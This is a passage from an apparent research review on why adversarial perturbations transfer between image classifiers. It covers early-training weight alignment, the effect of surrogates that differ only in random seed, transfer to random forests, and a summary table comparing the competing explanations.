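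The networks received different images during these early steps, so they had not memorised the same batch. The effect also appeared in convolutional networks, including one that learned to separate goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

BenShmuel traces the effect to the first layer. In simple fully connected networks, the first updates to different neurons' weights pointed in related directions, even between two networks trained on different images. The average angle between updates was 73.7° for one pair of architectures, a correlation of about 0.28, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. If the update is large enough to outweigh the initial random weights, the neurons' weights also become correlated, and so do the best attack directions.

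A likely reason for the transfer is that the update to a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Photographs share broad patterns of brightness, so different sums of them can resemble each other. If so, the effect should carry over to another domain only to the extent that the two domains have similar average brightness patterns. Transfer between photographs and X-rays would be a good test.

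Adam, a common training method, also strengthens the effect because its first step is nearly the same size for every weight, however small the gradient. BenShmuel suggests that the early alignment may persist and influence transfer between fully trained networks.

This is an early-layer explanation too, but it doesn't require general features such as edge detectors. It predicts that attacks will transfer before accuracy improves, and that they will transfer more strongly with more aggressive training settings. However, both networks in each pair learned the same two-class task. The reported angles also treat opposite directions as the same, so 140° counts as 40°. A perturbation in the opposite direction would make the second network more confident in its correct label, so a small angle doesn't always mean the attack transfers.

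### Surrogates that differ only in their random seed

Random starting weights also affect a surrogate after training. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same training images and settings, then used two as surrogates and 100 as victims. They made 100 perturbations for each of 100 images on both surrogates, with matching attack settings, and compared which perturbations fooled the victims.

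The two surrogates gave the same result for 80% of untargeted attacks and 82% of targeted attacks, but most of that agreement came from cases where neither surrogate's perturbation fooled a victim. Excluding those cases, agreement was 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. Perturbations from two surrogates with the same architecture and training data therefore often fooled different victims, or the same victims on different pictures.

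The early-layer account would predict more agreement between surrogates trained from different seeds, because their early features should be similar. However, the attack is designed to stay close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so small differences between networks can determine whether it works. A feature-level attack that uses its whole perturbation budget might depend less on the seed.

Attacks trained on two surrogates may also have the same average success rate but succeed on different images. A cross-domain result from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence about any particular image. It is also an uncertain basis for ranking two methods whose success rates differ by a few points. Zhang and colleagues trained five generators from different random starts, all with the same VGG-16 surrogate, which tests the effect of the random start but not of the surrogate.

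In another experiment, Katzir and Elovici computed perturbations on a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on 100 random forests, which classify inputs by combining many sequences of yes-or-no tests. The perturbations fooled the forests 74% of the time on average, but fooled other convolutional networks only 8% of the time. Random forests have no layers, so shared early filters can't explain their failures. The experiment had no random-noise control, so the forests may have been sensitive to any change in the pixels.

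### The predictions side by side

| Explanation | Prediction that separates it from shared early features | Result so far | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Transfer depends on shared predictive patterns, at any depth | Supported by the five architectures and the non-transferring perturbations | Within one domain |
| Superposition | Transfer depends on which features occur together in the training data | Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the data became more structured | Synthetic data only |
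| Similar architecture | Changing only the victim's design changes transfer | Large changes, but a shared design did not always help | Across domains |
| Input handling | Matching pixel scaling and image size improves transfer | Random normalisation helped; image size not separated from subject | Across domains, in part |
| Texture | Synthetic textures work without a surrogate | Indirect and mixed evidence; no direct test in these studies | Across domains, only indirectly |
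| Deep transformer features | Late layers of a very different surrogate transfer well | Strong on some victims, weaker on CIFAR and ResNet-50 | Across domains; choice of layer only within ImageNet |
| Robust features | Adversarial training improves a surrogate of the same design | Supported, most strongly for robust victims | Within one domain |
| Alignment early in training | Vulnerable directions align before accuracy improves | Alignment appeared after one training step | Within one domain |
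| Seed-specific boundaries | Surrogates that differ only in seed fool different victims or pictures | 27% agreement once shared failures to fool any victim are excluded | Within one domain |
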